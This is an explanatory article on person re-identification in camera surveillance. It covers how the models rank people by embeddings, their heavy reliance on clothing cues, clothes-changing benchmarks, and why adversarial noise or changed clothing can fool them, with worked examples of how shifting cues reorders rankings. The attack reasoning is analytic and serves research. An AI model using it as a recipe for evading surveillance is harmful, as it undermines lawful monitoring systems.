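# Why person re-identification models can be fooled through clothing, shoes and hairstyle

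## How person re-identification works

Person re-identification (re-ID) is the task of using one image of a person to find more images of them in footage from other cameras. A railway station may have dozens of cameras whose views do not overlap, so someone who leaves one view may appear in another minutes later, from a different angle and in different light. Re-ID software tries to link these sightings. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (Balasubramanian, 2026) lists security, smart cities and retail analytics among the uses of re-ID. Faces in such footage are often small, blurred or turned away, so the software compares people mostly by their overall appearance, including clothes and hair. Researchers have been asking how easily someone could mislead such a system, because people can change their clothes and anyone who has an image file can alter its pixels.

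### From one image to a ranked list

A separate program, called a person detector, first finds the people in each video frame and crops a rectangle around each one. Re-ID starts from these crops. An operator searches with one crop, called the query, and the software searches through the stored crops, called the gallery.

A neural network turns every crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as the crop's coordinates in an abstract space. Hermans, Beyer and Leibe (2017), in *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification*, for instance, trained a network that describes each image with 128 numbers. If training has gone well, two images of the same person get close embeddings even when camera and pose differ, and images of different people get distant ones. The software measures the distance from the query's embedding to every embedding in the gallery and sorts the gallery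 by it, nearest first. In the notation of a survey, *Evolution of ReID* (2025), with $f$ for the network, $q$ for the query and $g_1, \dots, g_n$ for the gallery, the best match is

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g_i} \, d\big(f(q), f(g_i)\big)$$

where $d$ is typically the straight-line (Euclidean) distance or the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings.

The software can compute the gallery's embeddings once and store them, as *In PRAISE of Attributes* (2026) describes. A new search then takes one pass through the network and many quick comparisons. A network that instead takes two images at once and outputs their similarity would have to run afresh for every pair of query and gallery image, as Hermans and colleagues point out. With stored embeddings, however, everything the search uses about a person has to fit into one list of numbers, so anyone who can alter that list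 can change the whole ranking.

The output is only a ranking of images, so one always comes first, even if the person never walked past any of the other cameras. An operator has to decide whether that image is a match, or someone has to choose a distance threshold for accepting it.

### Detection, face recognition and search by description

Person detection only locates people in a frame. Face recognition compares a face with a reference collection, often one of named people. Re-identification (re-ID) links one sighting of a person to another and does not need names. Eurasia Review's *When AI Cameras Invent A Journey Nobody Took*, an opinion piece of November 2026, uses an invented hospital to illustrate what can go wrong. One camera films somebody entering the pharmacy at 8:14, and another films a nurse crossing the lobby at 8:20. If software gives both the same identity, it infers a walk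 between the two places that neither camera recorded. A system's good score at detection or face matching is not evidence that it links sightings correctly.

In search by written description, the operator types words instead of supplying an image. A model such as CLIP, which places images and text in one shared space, then compares the words with the stored images. This kind of search now closely resembles re-ID. The software in *In PRAISE of Attributes* accepts either an image or text as the query and compares it with the same gallery embeddings.

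US police already search footage for people by hair, clothing and shoes. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, published in July 2026, drew on search records from Flock, a company best known for its licence-plate cameras. Flock's FreeForm feature accepts searches in everyday language, and 404 Media found that police departments had used it at least hundreds of times to look for people, including a "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise*, which relays the same report, quotes a search for a "white woman wearing grey shirt, blonde hair, black shorts with blue and white shoes". Because FreeForm is a text search, the records show what officers typed but don't prove how any re-ID product compares two images.

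### How a model learns the embedding

Early researchers designed the description of a person by hand. In *Scalable Person Re-identification*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2015) cut each image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels, described every patch by its colours, and counted the results in horizontal stripes from head to foot. With a single query image, this method ranked the right person first for about 34% of queries on their own test collection. Networks that learn the embedding from labelled examples soon replaced these hand-designed methods (*Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking*, 2026).

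The model is trained on a large set of cropped images, each labeled with a number that identifies the person in it. Developers usually combine two training signals. One comes from an identity classifier, an extra layer on top of the embedding with one output per person in the training set. Training adjusts the whole network until the output for the right person is the highest. For this to work across cameras, the embedding has to encode features that distinguish these people from one another. Training doesn't require those features to be build or gait, so the model can rely on a red jacket if that is enough to tell someone apart.

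The triplet loss works on distances directly. A triplet consists of an anchor image, a positive (another image of the same person) and a negative (an image of someone else). With $d_p$ for the distance from anchor to positive, $d_n$ for the distance from anchor to negative, and a margin $\alpha$, the loss is

$$L = \max(0,\; d_p - d_n + \alpha)$$

*Bag of Tricks and A Strong Baseline for Deep Person Re-identification* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a margin of 0.3. If the positive is at a distance of 0.3 and the negative at 0.5, the loss is 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.1. The positive is already closer than the negative, but the gap of 0.2 is smaller than the margin, so training continues to pull the positive closer and push the negative away. If the negative were at 0.6 or farther, the loss would be zero and the triplet would have no further effect. The paper adds that distances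 of 1.3 and 1.5 also give a loss of 0.1, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two distances.

The choice of triplets matters a great deal. Hermans and colleagues remark that a network learns almost nothing from repeated examples of different people in differently coloured clothes. They therefore fill each training batch with several images each of several people, then choose for every anchor image the farthest image of the same person and the nearest image of anyone else. As a result, much of the training signal comes from different people who look alike. This should make a network rely less on clothing colour, though how much less has to be tested by experiment.

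After training, developers discard the identity classifier, because the people in the test set do not appear in the training set and a classifier with 750 outputs can only assign a crop to one of its 750 training people. They keep the rest of the network, which produces an embedding for any crop, so the software can compare the embeddings of people who were not in the training set.

### Scores and test collections

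Researchers report two scores. Rank-1 is the share of queries whose top result is correct. Mean average precision (mAP) takes in the whole ranking. To get the average precision of a single query, one goes down the list, notes at each correct image what share of the images so far were correct, and averages these shares; mAP is the mean over all queries. Suppose a gallery of five images contains two of a certain woman, and three different photographs of her serve as queries:

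| Query | Positions of the two correct images | Top result correct? | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | yes | (1/1 + 2/2) / 2 = 1.00 |
| B | 1 and 5 | yes | (1/1 + 2/5) / 2 = 0.70 |
| C | 2 and 3 | no | (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58 |

Rank-1 is two out of three, or 67%, and mAP is 76%. Queries A and B count the same for rank-1, although one of B's two correct images is ranked last. Zheng and colleagues argued for mAP for this reason, since a query in their collection has an average of 14.8 correct images from other cameras. They also excluded images from the query's own camera from scoring, so that a model gets no credit for finding the neighbouring video frame.

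Their collection, Market-1501, contains 32,668 crops of 1,501 people from six cameras in front of a campus supermarket. *Person Transfer GAN to Bridge Domain Gap for Person Re-Identification* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced MSMT17, which contains 126,441 crops of 4,101 people from fifteen indoor and outdoor cameras on four days of one month. CUHK03 covers 1,467 people on a Hong Kong campus and includes both hand-drawn and automatically detected crops. DukeMTMC-reID contains 36,411 crops from eight cameras at Duke University and is derived from a larger video collection, DukeMTMC.

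Models score high on these collections when the training and test data come from the same place. In 2019, Luo and colleagues reached 94.5% rank-1 and 85.9% mAP on Market-1501, and 86.4% rank-1 on the Duke images. When they trained on Market-1501 and tested on Duke, rank-1 fell to 27.5%, and leaving out one of their training tricks raised it only to 41.4%. Much of what the network had learned evidently applied only to the cameras and people in its training data.

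The Duke video includes 85 minutes from each camera, all from one day in March 2014, according to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019). Hardly anybody changes clothes in 85 minutes, so an outfit is a nearly perfect clue to identity in this collection.

Duke University also withdrew DukeMTMC, taking down the dataset's website on 25 April 2019 after press reports led the university's ethics board to investigate. The board had approved filming in a defined indoor space, with access to the data on request, but the researchers filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. Carlo Tomasi, the professor who supervised the work, acknowledged both breaches and apologised in a letter to the student newspaper, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019). Researchers continued to use the dataset after it was withdrawn. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires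 Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined a fifth of the papers that cite DukeMTMC or its derivatives and counted 73 uses in papers from 2020 alone. An ethics review for the machine learning conference NeurIPS objected to one such paper on the grounds that many of the students probably did not know they were being filmed.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model's output wrong. Against an ordinary image classifier, the attacker tries to cause a wrong label. A re-ID model in use no longer uses labels, so the attacker instead tries to increase the altered image's distance from the person's other images or reduce its distance from a stranger's. If the earlier distances of 0.3 to the right person and 0.5 to the wrong one become 0.5 and 0.4, the model ranks the stranger first.

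If the alteration is faint noise, researchers limit it with a perturbation budget, written ε: the most that any pixel value may change. For an original image $x$ and an altered image $x'$, the condition is

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a common limit on how much an attack may change each value is 8. A value of 120 can then become anything from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3% of the range in either direction, which a human viewer will hardly notice. Such small changes can still mislead a network because there are so many values to change. A crop of 256 by 128 pixels, the size that Luo and colleagues use, has three colour values per pixel, or 98,304 in total, and tiny changes that each move the embedding the same way add up. To add this noise, an attacker needs access to the digital image after the camera has taken it. Wearing a different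 coat requires no such access, but it changes pixel values by far more than 8, and the limit does not apply to it.

What an attacker can do depends heavily on how much they know about the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can calculate which direction of change in each pixel value moves the embedding most. An attacker with black-box access doesn't have the weights and can at most submit images and look at the results. An outsider attacking a working surveillance system normally has only black-box access, and may not even be able to submit images.

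An attacker without access to the target model usually builds the attack on a surrogate model, then tries it on the target. Transfer is the success of an attack against models or datasets it was not built on. Transfer tests vary widely in difficulty. The target may be a different network trained on the same Market-1501 images as the surrogate, or it may be trained on images from other cameras, of other people in another season's clothes. A transfer figure means little without knowing which kind of test produced it.

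## What appearance cues the models rely on

An appearance cue is a part of someone's look that an observer can name, such as a red jacket, white shoes, short hair or a backpack. In *Composite-Attribute Person Re-Identification via Pose-Guided Disentanglement*, Patwari, Vesdapunt and colleagues sort these cues into five groups: head and hair, upper clothing, lower clothing, feet, and a remainder that includes accessories and belongings. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2017) use finer lists in *Improving Person Re-identification by Attribute and Identity Learning*. They labelled the people in Market-1501 with 27 attributes, including hair length, sleeve length, hats, bags, eight colours of upper clothing and nine of lower clothing. They labelled the people in the Duke images with 23, including boots and whether the shoes are dark or light. Both lists also include gender.

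Re-ID depends on cues like these because every image in the gallery shows a person, so the model needs details that distinguish one person from another. A single cue is rarely enough, so the model has to combine several. In Celeb-ReID-Light, a collection of celebrity photographs, more than 30% of the people match the words "long pants", according to Patwari and colleagues.

A clear face would be a better clue, but surveillance crops rarely contain one. In *How important are faces for person re-identification?*, Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues (2020) ran a face detector at its default setting on VIPeR, an early re-ID collection, and found faces in only 5.7% of one camera's images. They also blurred the faces in five collections and tested six models trained on the unblurred images. Average mAP fell from 58.07% to 56.68%, and average rank-1 from 66.69% to 65.45%. Training on blurred images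 recovered about half of the lost mAP. The detector missed roughly a tenth of the faces in Market-1501 and the Duke images, so the full effect may be somewhat larger, but these models clearly got most of their information from something other than faces. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) also reports only a marginal loss from blurring. Its re-ID model outperformed face recognition even on queries with clearly visible faces, and combining the two slightly lowered accuracy.

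Clothes cover much of the crop, and in standard datasets such as the Duke images, each person's clothes hardly change. Lin and colleagues labelled each person rather than each image, so someone with a backpack keeps the label "backpack" even in images where it isn't visible. This works only if people keep the same outfit throughout the dataset. A network trained on such data sees few examples of the same person in different clothes, so it doesn't learn that a person's outfit can change.

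### What would count as reliance

Researchers often write that a model "uses" or "relies on" a cue, but their experiments support three different claims. For example, one experiment might show that a simple classifier can tell from the embedding alone whether someone's shoes are dark or light. Another might show that a model becomes more accurate if its training includes labels for shoe colour. To test whether a model relies on shoe colour, an experimenter has to change the shoes, leave the rest of the image alone, and check whether the ranking changes. Blurring faces is an experiment of this kind, and it showed that the models relied on faces very little.

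Most of the evidence on which cues can be read from re-ID networks concerns body and viewpoint. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) shows that logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, could predict a person's gender and the direction the person was facing, even though the networks had learned only to identify people. *A Quantitative Evaluation of the Expressivity of BMI, Pose and Gender* (2025) compares how strongly the final attention layer of several re-ID networks encodes four properties. Body mass index was encoded most strongly, followed by the vertical viewing angle, gender, and the direction the person was facing.

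All the networks in *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* retained information about which way a person was facing, which a good model should ignore because it doesn't help identify anyone. The stronger networks seemed to retain more such irrelevant information than the weaker ones. However, a classifier can detect a faint pattern among the hundreds or thousands of numbers in an embedding even if that pattern barely affects the distance between two images. *AttriBE* (2026) infers from a similar analysis that identity representations "rely heavily" on structural cues that persist across types of camera. But the analysis measures how much information a network's layers encode, which isn't enough to establish what decides a ranking.

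### Teaching a model about cues

Lin and colleagues tested in 2017 whether attribute labels make re-ID more accurate. They started from a network with an identity classifier and added one small classifier for each attribute, so that the network had to predict "backpack: yes" and "sleeves: short" along with the person's number. With $M$ attributes, the training loss was

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{ID}} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} L_{\text{att}}^{(i)}$$

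where $L_{\text{ID}}$ penalises wrong identities, each $L_{\text{att}}^{(i)}$ penalises wrong predictions of one attribute, and $\lambda$, which they set to 8, balances the two. For searching, they compared only embeddings, as in ordinary re-ID.

Adding attribute labels raised rank-1 accuracy from 73.69% to 84.29% and mAP from 51.48% to 64.67% on Market-1501, and raised rank-1 from 64.22% to 70.69% on the Duke images. A network trained on the attribute labels alone still ranked the right person first for 49.76% of queries on Market-1501, so a rough description of someone's appearance is often enough to identify them in this collection. But the gain from adding the labels partly reflects a weak baseline, since Luo and colleagues got better results two years later without them.

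Lin and colleagues also removed one attribute at a time from training. On Market-1501, the largest loss came from removing the type of bag, which lowered rank-1 accuracy by 2.34 points. On the Duke images, it came from removing shoe colour, which lowered rank-1 accuracy by 4.85 points. Removing the hat label slightly improved the results. The shoe result does not prove that the model relies on shoes, because only the training labels changed and the test images still showed everyone's shoes. It may even suggest that the model makes little use of shoes without the label, since a label helps most when it trains a network to use a small region that it would otherwise miss.

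Newer models use CLIP to add text descriptions. *A Pedestrian is Worth One Prompt* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptSG, which turns each image into a pseudo-word, a learned list of numbers that takes the place of a word in the sentence "A photo of a … person". CLIP's text encoder processes the sentence, and the result determines how much weight the model gives to each patch of the image. The model is trained so that the sentence matches images of the right person better than images of others, which pushes the pseudo-word to capture that person's appearance.

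PromptSG, which represents a person's whole look with one pseudo-word, reached 97.0% rank-1 and 94.6% mAP on Market-1501, and 87.2% mAP on the harder MSMT17. When Yang and colleagues trained it with the plain sentence "A photo of a person" instead, mAP fell to 92.0% on Market-1501 and 85.3% on MSMT17. When they kept the pseudo-word in training and used the plain sentence only for searching, mAP on Market-1501 was 94.1%, so the pseudo-word helps mainly during training. Because the pseudo-word covers the whole look, these scores don't separate the jacket's contribution from the hair's.

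*When Person Re-Identification Meets Event Camera*, a 2026 paper by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, also uses explicit attributes. Its model combines ordinary video with the output of an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness. A separate program predicts attributes such as "Male, Jacket, Bald", and the model receives these words along with a list of what the person lacks, such as "Not Long Hair". On the team's own dataset, EvReID, the attributes raised mAP from 49.2% to 62.3%. On a version of the older video collection MARS with simulated event data, mAP rose only from 86.8% to 87.2%. The team had added eleven kinds of noise to the ordinary video in EvReID, including motion blur and bad weather, so attributes may help most when the images are poor. The gain depends heavily on the dataset and is weak evidence of which cues an ordinary re-ID model uses.

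### Splitting a distance into cues

Another approach starts from the distance that a finished model has computed and asks which cues account for it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Person Re-Identification with Attribute-guided Metric Distillation*, attached a second network, the interpreter, to a trained re-ID model. For each of $M$ attributes the interpreter marks the relevant image regions and computes a separate distance $d_k$ from them. Its training makes these parts add up to the model's own distance $d$:

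$$d \approx \sum_{k=1}^{M} d_k$$

An explanation might then say that a coat accounts for 40% of the distance between two people and a bag for 25%.

Many different splits give the same sum, and Chen and colleagues warn that an interpreter trained on the sum alone tends to assign nearly everything to a few dominant attributes. They therefore added a rule that if two people differ in $M_E$ of the $M$ attributes, those attributes should together account for at least $(M_E/M)^{v}$ of the distance, with $v$ between 0 and 1. For example, if two people differ in 4 of 25 attributes and $v$ is 0.5, those 4 attributes are 16% of the list but should account for at least 40% of the distance. The rule is plausible, since a difference between two people ought to come from the attributes that differ. However, the percentages partly reflect this assumption, so they are weak evidence about the model itself.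 The method also doesn't alter the images, so it cannot show how a new coat would affect a ranking.

Chen and colleagues observe that large items such as coats and trousers tend to outweigh small ones such as hats and shoes, even if the small ones would distinguish two people better.

### When people change their clothes

Clothes-changing benchmarks come closest to a direct test of how much models rely on clothing. They contain images of the same people in different outfits, so researchers can run one model on queries where the clothes match and on queries where they do not. *Dual-stream Relation-modeling Disentanglement for Cloth-Changing Person Re-Identification* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) does this on PRCC, one of the most widely used of these benchmarks. It compares five sizes and types of EVA02, a family of pre-trained image networks, each with ordinary re-ID training (an identity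 classifier and a triplet loss). The last row shows the largest network trained to ignore clothing with the paper's own method, DRDnet.

| Network | Rank-1, same clothes | Rank-1, changed clothes | Points lost | mAP, changed clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02, tiny | 96.4% | 36.6% | 59.8 | 31.6% |
| EVA02, base | 99.9% | 47.0% | 52.9 | 44.0% |
| EVA02, large | 99.9% | 48.6% | 51.3 | 47.2% |
| EVA02-CLIP, base | 100.0% | 55.3% | 44.7 | 52.0% |
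| EVA02-CLIP, large | 100.0% | 61.2% | 38.8 | 57.3% |
| EVA02-CLIP, large, with DRDnet | 100.0% | 71.4% | 28.6 | 68.1% |

With ordinary training, even the best of these networks went from a perfect score when people wore the same clothes to missing nearly four people in ten when they changed. The networks had also trained on clothes-changing data, so a model that had only seen collections like Market-1501 would probably do worse. Four of the five networks with ordinary training score 99.9% or 100% on same clothes but only 47.0% to 61.2% on changed clothes, so a benchmark without clothing changes cannot distinguish a model that recognises people from one that mostly recognises outfits.

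A score of 61.2% is still far better than guessing, so the network gets useful information from something other than the clothes that changed. It could be using the face, hair, build, shoes or a bag, but we can't tell which from the score.

On LTCC, another clothes-changing collection, DRDnet scored 52.8% rank-1 and only 29.9% mAP with changed clothes, compared with 84.6% rank-1 in the standard test. The standard test includes both same-clothes and changed-clothes queries, so the 31.8-point gap in rank-1 probably understates the difference between same-clothes and changed-clothes accuracy. Of the fourteen methods that Huang and colleagues compared, DRDnet had the highest changed-clothes scores on LTCC and the highest changed-clothes rank-1 on PRCC, at 71.4%.

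The loss can't all be attributed to clothing, because people usually change clothes between one day and the next, when the light, camera angle, hairstyle or bag may also have changed. A cleaner experiment would photograph the same people on two days in the same clothes and on two days in different clothes. Still, a loss of 39 to 60 points is very large compared with the loss of about one point from blurring faces, even though the two experiments used different models and data. This is strong evidence that the models rely on clothing as a whole.

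### Two nurses, one coat

The example below shows how this reliance affects matching when two people wear the same uniform and when one person changes coats. Its numbers are invented, but they follow Chen and colleagues' idea that a distance is roughly a sum of contributions from separate cues. The query image shows a nurse in a blue coat.

| Gallery image | Coat | Trousers | Shoes | Hair | Everything else | Distance |
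|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse, same coat | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| A colleague in the same uniform | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| A visitor in a similar blue coat | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| The nurse in a new red coat | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

Because of the uniform, the colleague ranks close behind the nurse's own image in the same coat. The shared clothes add almost nothing to either distance, so hair, build and other details decide the order. These differences are small, so bad lighting could reverse the order. The new coat causes a larger error because it adds a large distance between two images of the same woman, so she ranks behind a visitor who resembles her only in the coat.

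The changed-clothes scores on PRCC support this account of the coat, although people there may have changed more than one garment. For the uniform, the nearest evidence comes from people who merely share a description. *Adversarial Attribute-Image Person Re-identification* (Yin, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) grouped people whose attribute labels were all identical and counted 484 different descriptions in the test set of Market-1501. The full test set has 750 people, so many of them share gender, hair length, clothing colours and every other label with somebody else. PromptSG still ranks the right person first for 97.0% of queries there, so it must often tell such people apart by details that the labels leave out.

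Those details may still be clothing, such as a logo, a shade of grey or the cut of a shirt. Real uniforms would remove most of them. Errors can occur even without uniforms, as in Lin and colleagues' example of a re-ID system confusing two people in similar blue and black clothes. A proper test would use a gallery of identically dressed people and report how often the model picks the right person.

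### Shoes and hair

Nearly all the strong evidence concerns clothing, and mostly whole outfits. Scores on the PRCC and LTCC datasets do not separate the effects of a new jacket from those of new trousers, or the effects of new shoes from those of a new haircut. The term "clothing" also often excludes shoes. To train DRDnet, Huang and colleagues whited out coats, tops, dresses, trousers, skirts, socks, scarves and gloves, but left hair and shoes visible.

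For shoes, the most specific measurement is the 4.85-point drop on the Duke images when Lin and colleagues removed the shoe-colour label from training. There is even less evidence for hair. Lin and colleagues' network predicted hair length correctly for 83.65% of the test images in Market-1501, but it had trained on hair labels, so this shows only that a network can learn to recognise hair length. Dietlmeier and colleagues' experiment with faces could easily be adapted to shoes by blurring or recolouring everyone's shoes, leaving the rest of each image unchanged, and measuring how far mAP falls. The same could be done with hair, though a blurred patch may itself disturb a model and would need a comparison with equally large blurred patches elsewhere.

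This gap matters for AP-Attack, a noise attack that targets clothing, hair, shoes and carried items separately. Bian, Liu and colleagues justify this design in *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (2025) by stating that re-ID models rely "heavily" on subtle differences in features such as clothing, shoes and hairstyle. They assume this and do not measure it directly. They also write that people generally count as different individuals if they differ in even one such feature. That is too strong as a description of the models, because a network with ordinary training still ranked the right person first for 61.2% of the changed-clothes queries on PRCC. Heavy reliance on clothing is well supported, but it is still unknown whether changing only the shoes or only the hair would alter many rankings.

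## Why reliance on a few cues can make a model easy to fool

A re-ID model that relies on clothing will make mistakes when people change their clothes. This reliance alone doesn't imply that faint noise can fool the model, because noise that changes each pixel value by at most 8 leaves a coat looking the same. That conclusion requires several more assumptions, and the evidence is stronger for some of them than for others.

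### Three ways a cue can change

Suppose a camera films a man in a blue coat and later in a red one. Both images are accurate, but the model may fail to match them because it correctly detects different coats and wrongly concludes that the wearers are different people. Clothing changes like this probably account for most of the accuracy that ordinary networks lost on PRCC.

Alternatively, somebody may have visibly altered the coat by recolouring it in the image file or printing a pattern on the fabric. A human observer would see the alteration too, but might not suspect its purpose.

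Finally, someone may have added faint noise to the image. A human still sees a blue coat, but the noise has moved the image's embedding towards those of people in red coats, so the model is wrong about the coat itself.

An imaginary program that identifies people only by the average colour of their coats shows why the difference matters. A blue coat might have average red, green and blue values of 40, 60 and 160, and a red coat 160, 50 and 40. Changing from one to the other defeats the program completely. Noise that changes each colour value by at most 8 can raise the average red value only from 40 to 48, a fifteenth of the way to 160. So although the program relies entirely on one cue, faint noise can fool it only if someone else in the gallery wears a coat of almost the same shade.

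The program's rule is an extreme case of a shortcut, a rule that works well on the usual test data but fails when conditions change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. Recognising people by their outfits is a shortcut, but not every shortcut is sensitive to noise. Noise can fool the model only if tiny pixel changes can also upset how it measures the coat.

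### The argument in four steps

The case for attacking cues with noise can be written as four premises:

1. Matches rest on a few cues.
2. Different models use the same cues.
3. Small pixel changes can shift how a model encodes a cue.
4. A small shift reorders the ranking when the gallery contains a lookalike.

If all four hold, an attacker can build noise that shifts the cues on a surrogate model and expect it to mislead models the attacker has never seen. The conclusion about unseen models depends especially on different models using the same cues. If they didn't, the argument would explain only why an attack works on the surrogate.

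### An example with five cues

In this invented example, an embedding has five numbers, one each for upper clothing, lower clothing, hair, shoes and carried items. The query is 0 on all of them. The true match, another image of the same woman, differs by 0.1 on every cue because the light and camera angle have changed. A lookalike has the same values as the true match except for her shoes, which are at 0.6. A stranger is at 0.6 on every cue.

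An attacker now shifts the query's values, and the software ranks the three gallery images by Euclidean distance:

| Shift to the query | Distance to true match | Distance to lookalike | Distance to stranger | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.63 | 1.34 | True match |
| 0.4 on shoes | 0.36 | 0.28 | 1.22 | Lookalike |
| 0.4 on all five cues | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.45 | Stranger |

To find the exact tipping points, let $\delta$ be the list of shifts, $t$ the true match and $w$ a wrong image. Because the query starts at zero, the wrong image comes out ahead of the true match when

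$$2\,\delta \cdot (w - t) > \lVert w \rVert^2 - \lVert t \rVert^2$$

For the lookalike, every term except the one for shoes cancels, so the condition becomes $\delta_{\text{shoes}} > 0.35$, the midpoint between 0.1 and 0.6. For the stranger, the five shifts have to add up to more than 1.75. The attacker can shift the shoes alone by that much, which is far outside the range of shoes in this gallery, or shift all five cues by a little more than 0.35 each.

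A model that depends on only a few cues is therefore easier to fool through any one of them. If a model used $n$ equally weighted cues, a shift on a single cue would have to exceed $0.35n$ to put the stranger ahead of the true match. That threshold is 1.75 with five cues and 0.35 with one. The model's reliance on few cues helps an attacker much less if they can shift every cue at once, because just over 0.35 per cue is then enough for any number of cues.

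A second model ignores shoes, so its embedding has only the other four numbers. A shoes-only attack changes none of its distances and fails. Even before the attack, though, this model can't distinguish the lookalike from the true match, since they differ only in their shoes. It would need another detail, such as build, to rank them correctly. Shifting all the cues by 0.4 still works on this model, because the distance to the true match becomes 0.60 and the distance to the stranger 0.40. An attacker who doesn't know which cues an unseen model uses therefore has a reason to attack all of them.

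Real embeddings don't necessarily separate cues like this, because training doesn't assign any of their numbers to shoes. *Re-ID done right* (2018) offers some evidence that they do so roughly. For pairs of images, it picked out the five numbers in the embedding that contributed most to the similarity and highlighted the image regions that activated them. The regions were fairly small and tended to show the type of clothing, such as trouser or sleeve length. The evidence consists of example images, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

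In the Duke images, Chen and colleagues' interpreter marked the head as well as the feet as relevant to "boots". They attribute this to the dataset, where boots, hair length and being female are strongly correlated. Noise aimed at boots might then shift the encoding of hair too, and could even affect a model that ignores footwear. This overlap between cues could help an attacker, but it would make the result of a shoes-only attack harder to predict.

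### Few cues, shared between models

The large drops in performance when people change clothes are good evidence that matches depend heavily on clothing. *What really matters for person re-identification?* (Psalta, Tsironis and Karantzalos, 2025) examines the contribution of individual attributes, such as a hat or a particular colour of trousers. Psalta and colleagues added a small trainable module for each attribute to a CLIP-based re-ID network. Human-made labels determined which modules were active for each image, even during testing. They trained and tested the network with about two dozen combinations of attributes on Market-1501 and a similar number on the Duke images, then used regression to estimate how much each attribute added to mAP.

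| Attribute | Market-1501, points of mAP added | Duke images, points of mAP added |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of lower clothing | 1.98 | 0.60 |
| Colour of upper clothing | 1.38 | 0.29 (not significant) |
| Backpack | 0.69 | 0.37 (not significant) |
| Hair length | 0.39 (not significant) | no label |
| Shoe colour | no label | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Hat | −0.11 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

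Clothing colour has a much larger effect than hair, shoes or hats. The small effect of shoe colour also makes it less likely that shoes matter as much as Lin and colleagues' results suggested, although their study measured rank-1 accuracy on a much older network.

The ranking partly reflects how informative the labels are. The network receives the same label for a person in the query and in the gallery, so a label with nine possible colours narrows down the candidates far more than a label for hats, which few people in the data wear. Psalta and colleagues suggest that hats mattered little because they are rare. The images still showed every cue even when its module was inactive, so this experiment, like Lin and colleagues', doesn't measure how much an ordinary network relies on a cue.

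*Person Re-identification with Bias-controlled Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that pose and camera view also affect re-ID embeddings, and that this is visible in the wrong images that rank near the top. An attack might work partly by shifting the apparent viewpoint, in which case clothing alone would not fully explain it.

There is fairly strong evidence that different models rely on clothing. *Learning Shape Representations for Clothing Variations in Person Re-Identification* (2020) tested six standard re-ID methods on data that simulated changes of clothing colour, and all six became much less accurate. Those methods are now old, but the EVA02 networks tested on PRCC in 2026 had the same weakness. Psalta and colleagues, however, tested only one family of models, so their ranking of cues may not hold for others.

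Training can change which cues a model uses. In *When Person Re-identification Meets Changing Clothes* (2020), a model meant to recognize people after they change clothes focused on faces and feet instead of the large areas of the body. It should therefore be less vulnerable to attacks that target coats, but might be more vulnerable to attacks that target shoes.

Two models that rely on coat colour may compute it differently, so noise that makes one encode a blue coat as red could leave the other's encoding unchanged. To work on an unseen model, an attack needs both models to use the same cue and be sensitive to similar pixel changes. Recolouring clothes can't test for that similar sensitivity, because a large, visible change of colour affects any model that uses colour at all.

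### What faint noise does to a cue

Faint noise can move an embedding a long way. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*, attacked an undefended ResNet-50, a common image network, with white-box access and a noise limit of 8. The attack pushed each query's embedding away from other images of the same person and towards the person whose images were farthest away. On Market-1501, mAP fell from 78.49% to 0.20%, and on the Duke images from 68.83% to 0.10%.

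This attack did not target any particular cue, so its success doesn't show that the noise changed how the network encoded coats or shoes. The noise may have moved the embedding in a direction that doesn't correspond to any feature a person could name.

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Semantic and Label Perturbation Attack for Pedestrian Attribute Recognition*, come closer to a direct test. They attacked a model that lists a pedestrian's attributes, such as gender, hairstyle and type of clothing. They replaced the correct labels with wrong ones for the same part of the body, for example one kind of upper clothing with another. Then, keeping the model fixed, they trained a single noise pattern for all the images in a dataset, limited to 10 out of 255, to push the model's answers towards the wrong labels. They report that this significantly reduced the model's accuracy, so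 faint noise can make a network report the wrong clothes. But this model was trained to name attributes, and a re-ID network might encode clothing in a way that is harder to disturb.

Bian and colleagues checked whether the noise from AP-Attack changed individual cues. For each cue, they used ChatGPT to build a vocabulary of descriptive words, then found the two words closest to the cue's representation. For clean images, these words generally described the person correctly. After the attack, the closest words changed for most cues. Because the noise was trained to change these representations, the test confirms that the training worked, but it can't show that an unseen re-ID model would also encode different shoes.

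### How much depends on lookalikes

The geometry of the five-cue example shows that a small shift can move a lookalike to the top of the ranking. Lookalikes are common, at least in Market-1501, where many people share every attribute label with someone else.

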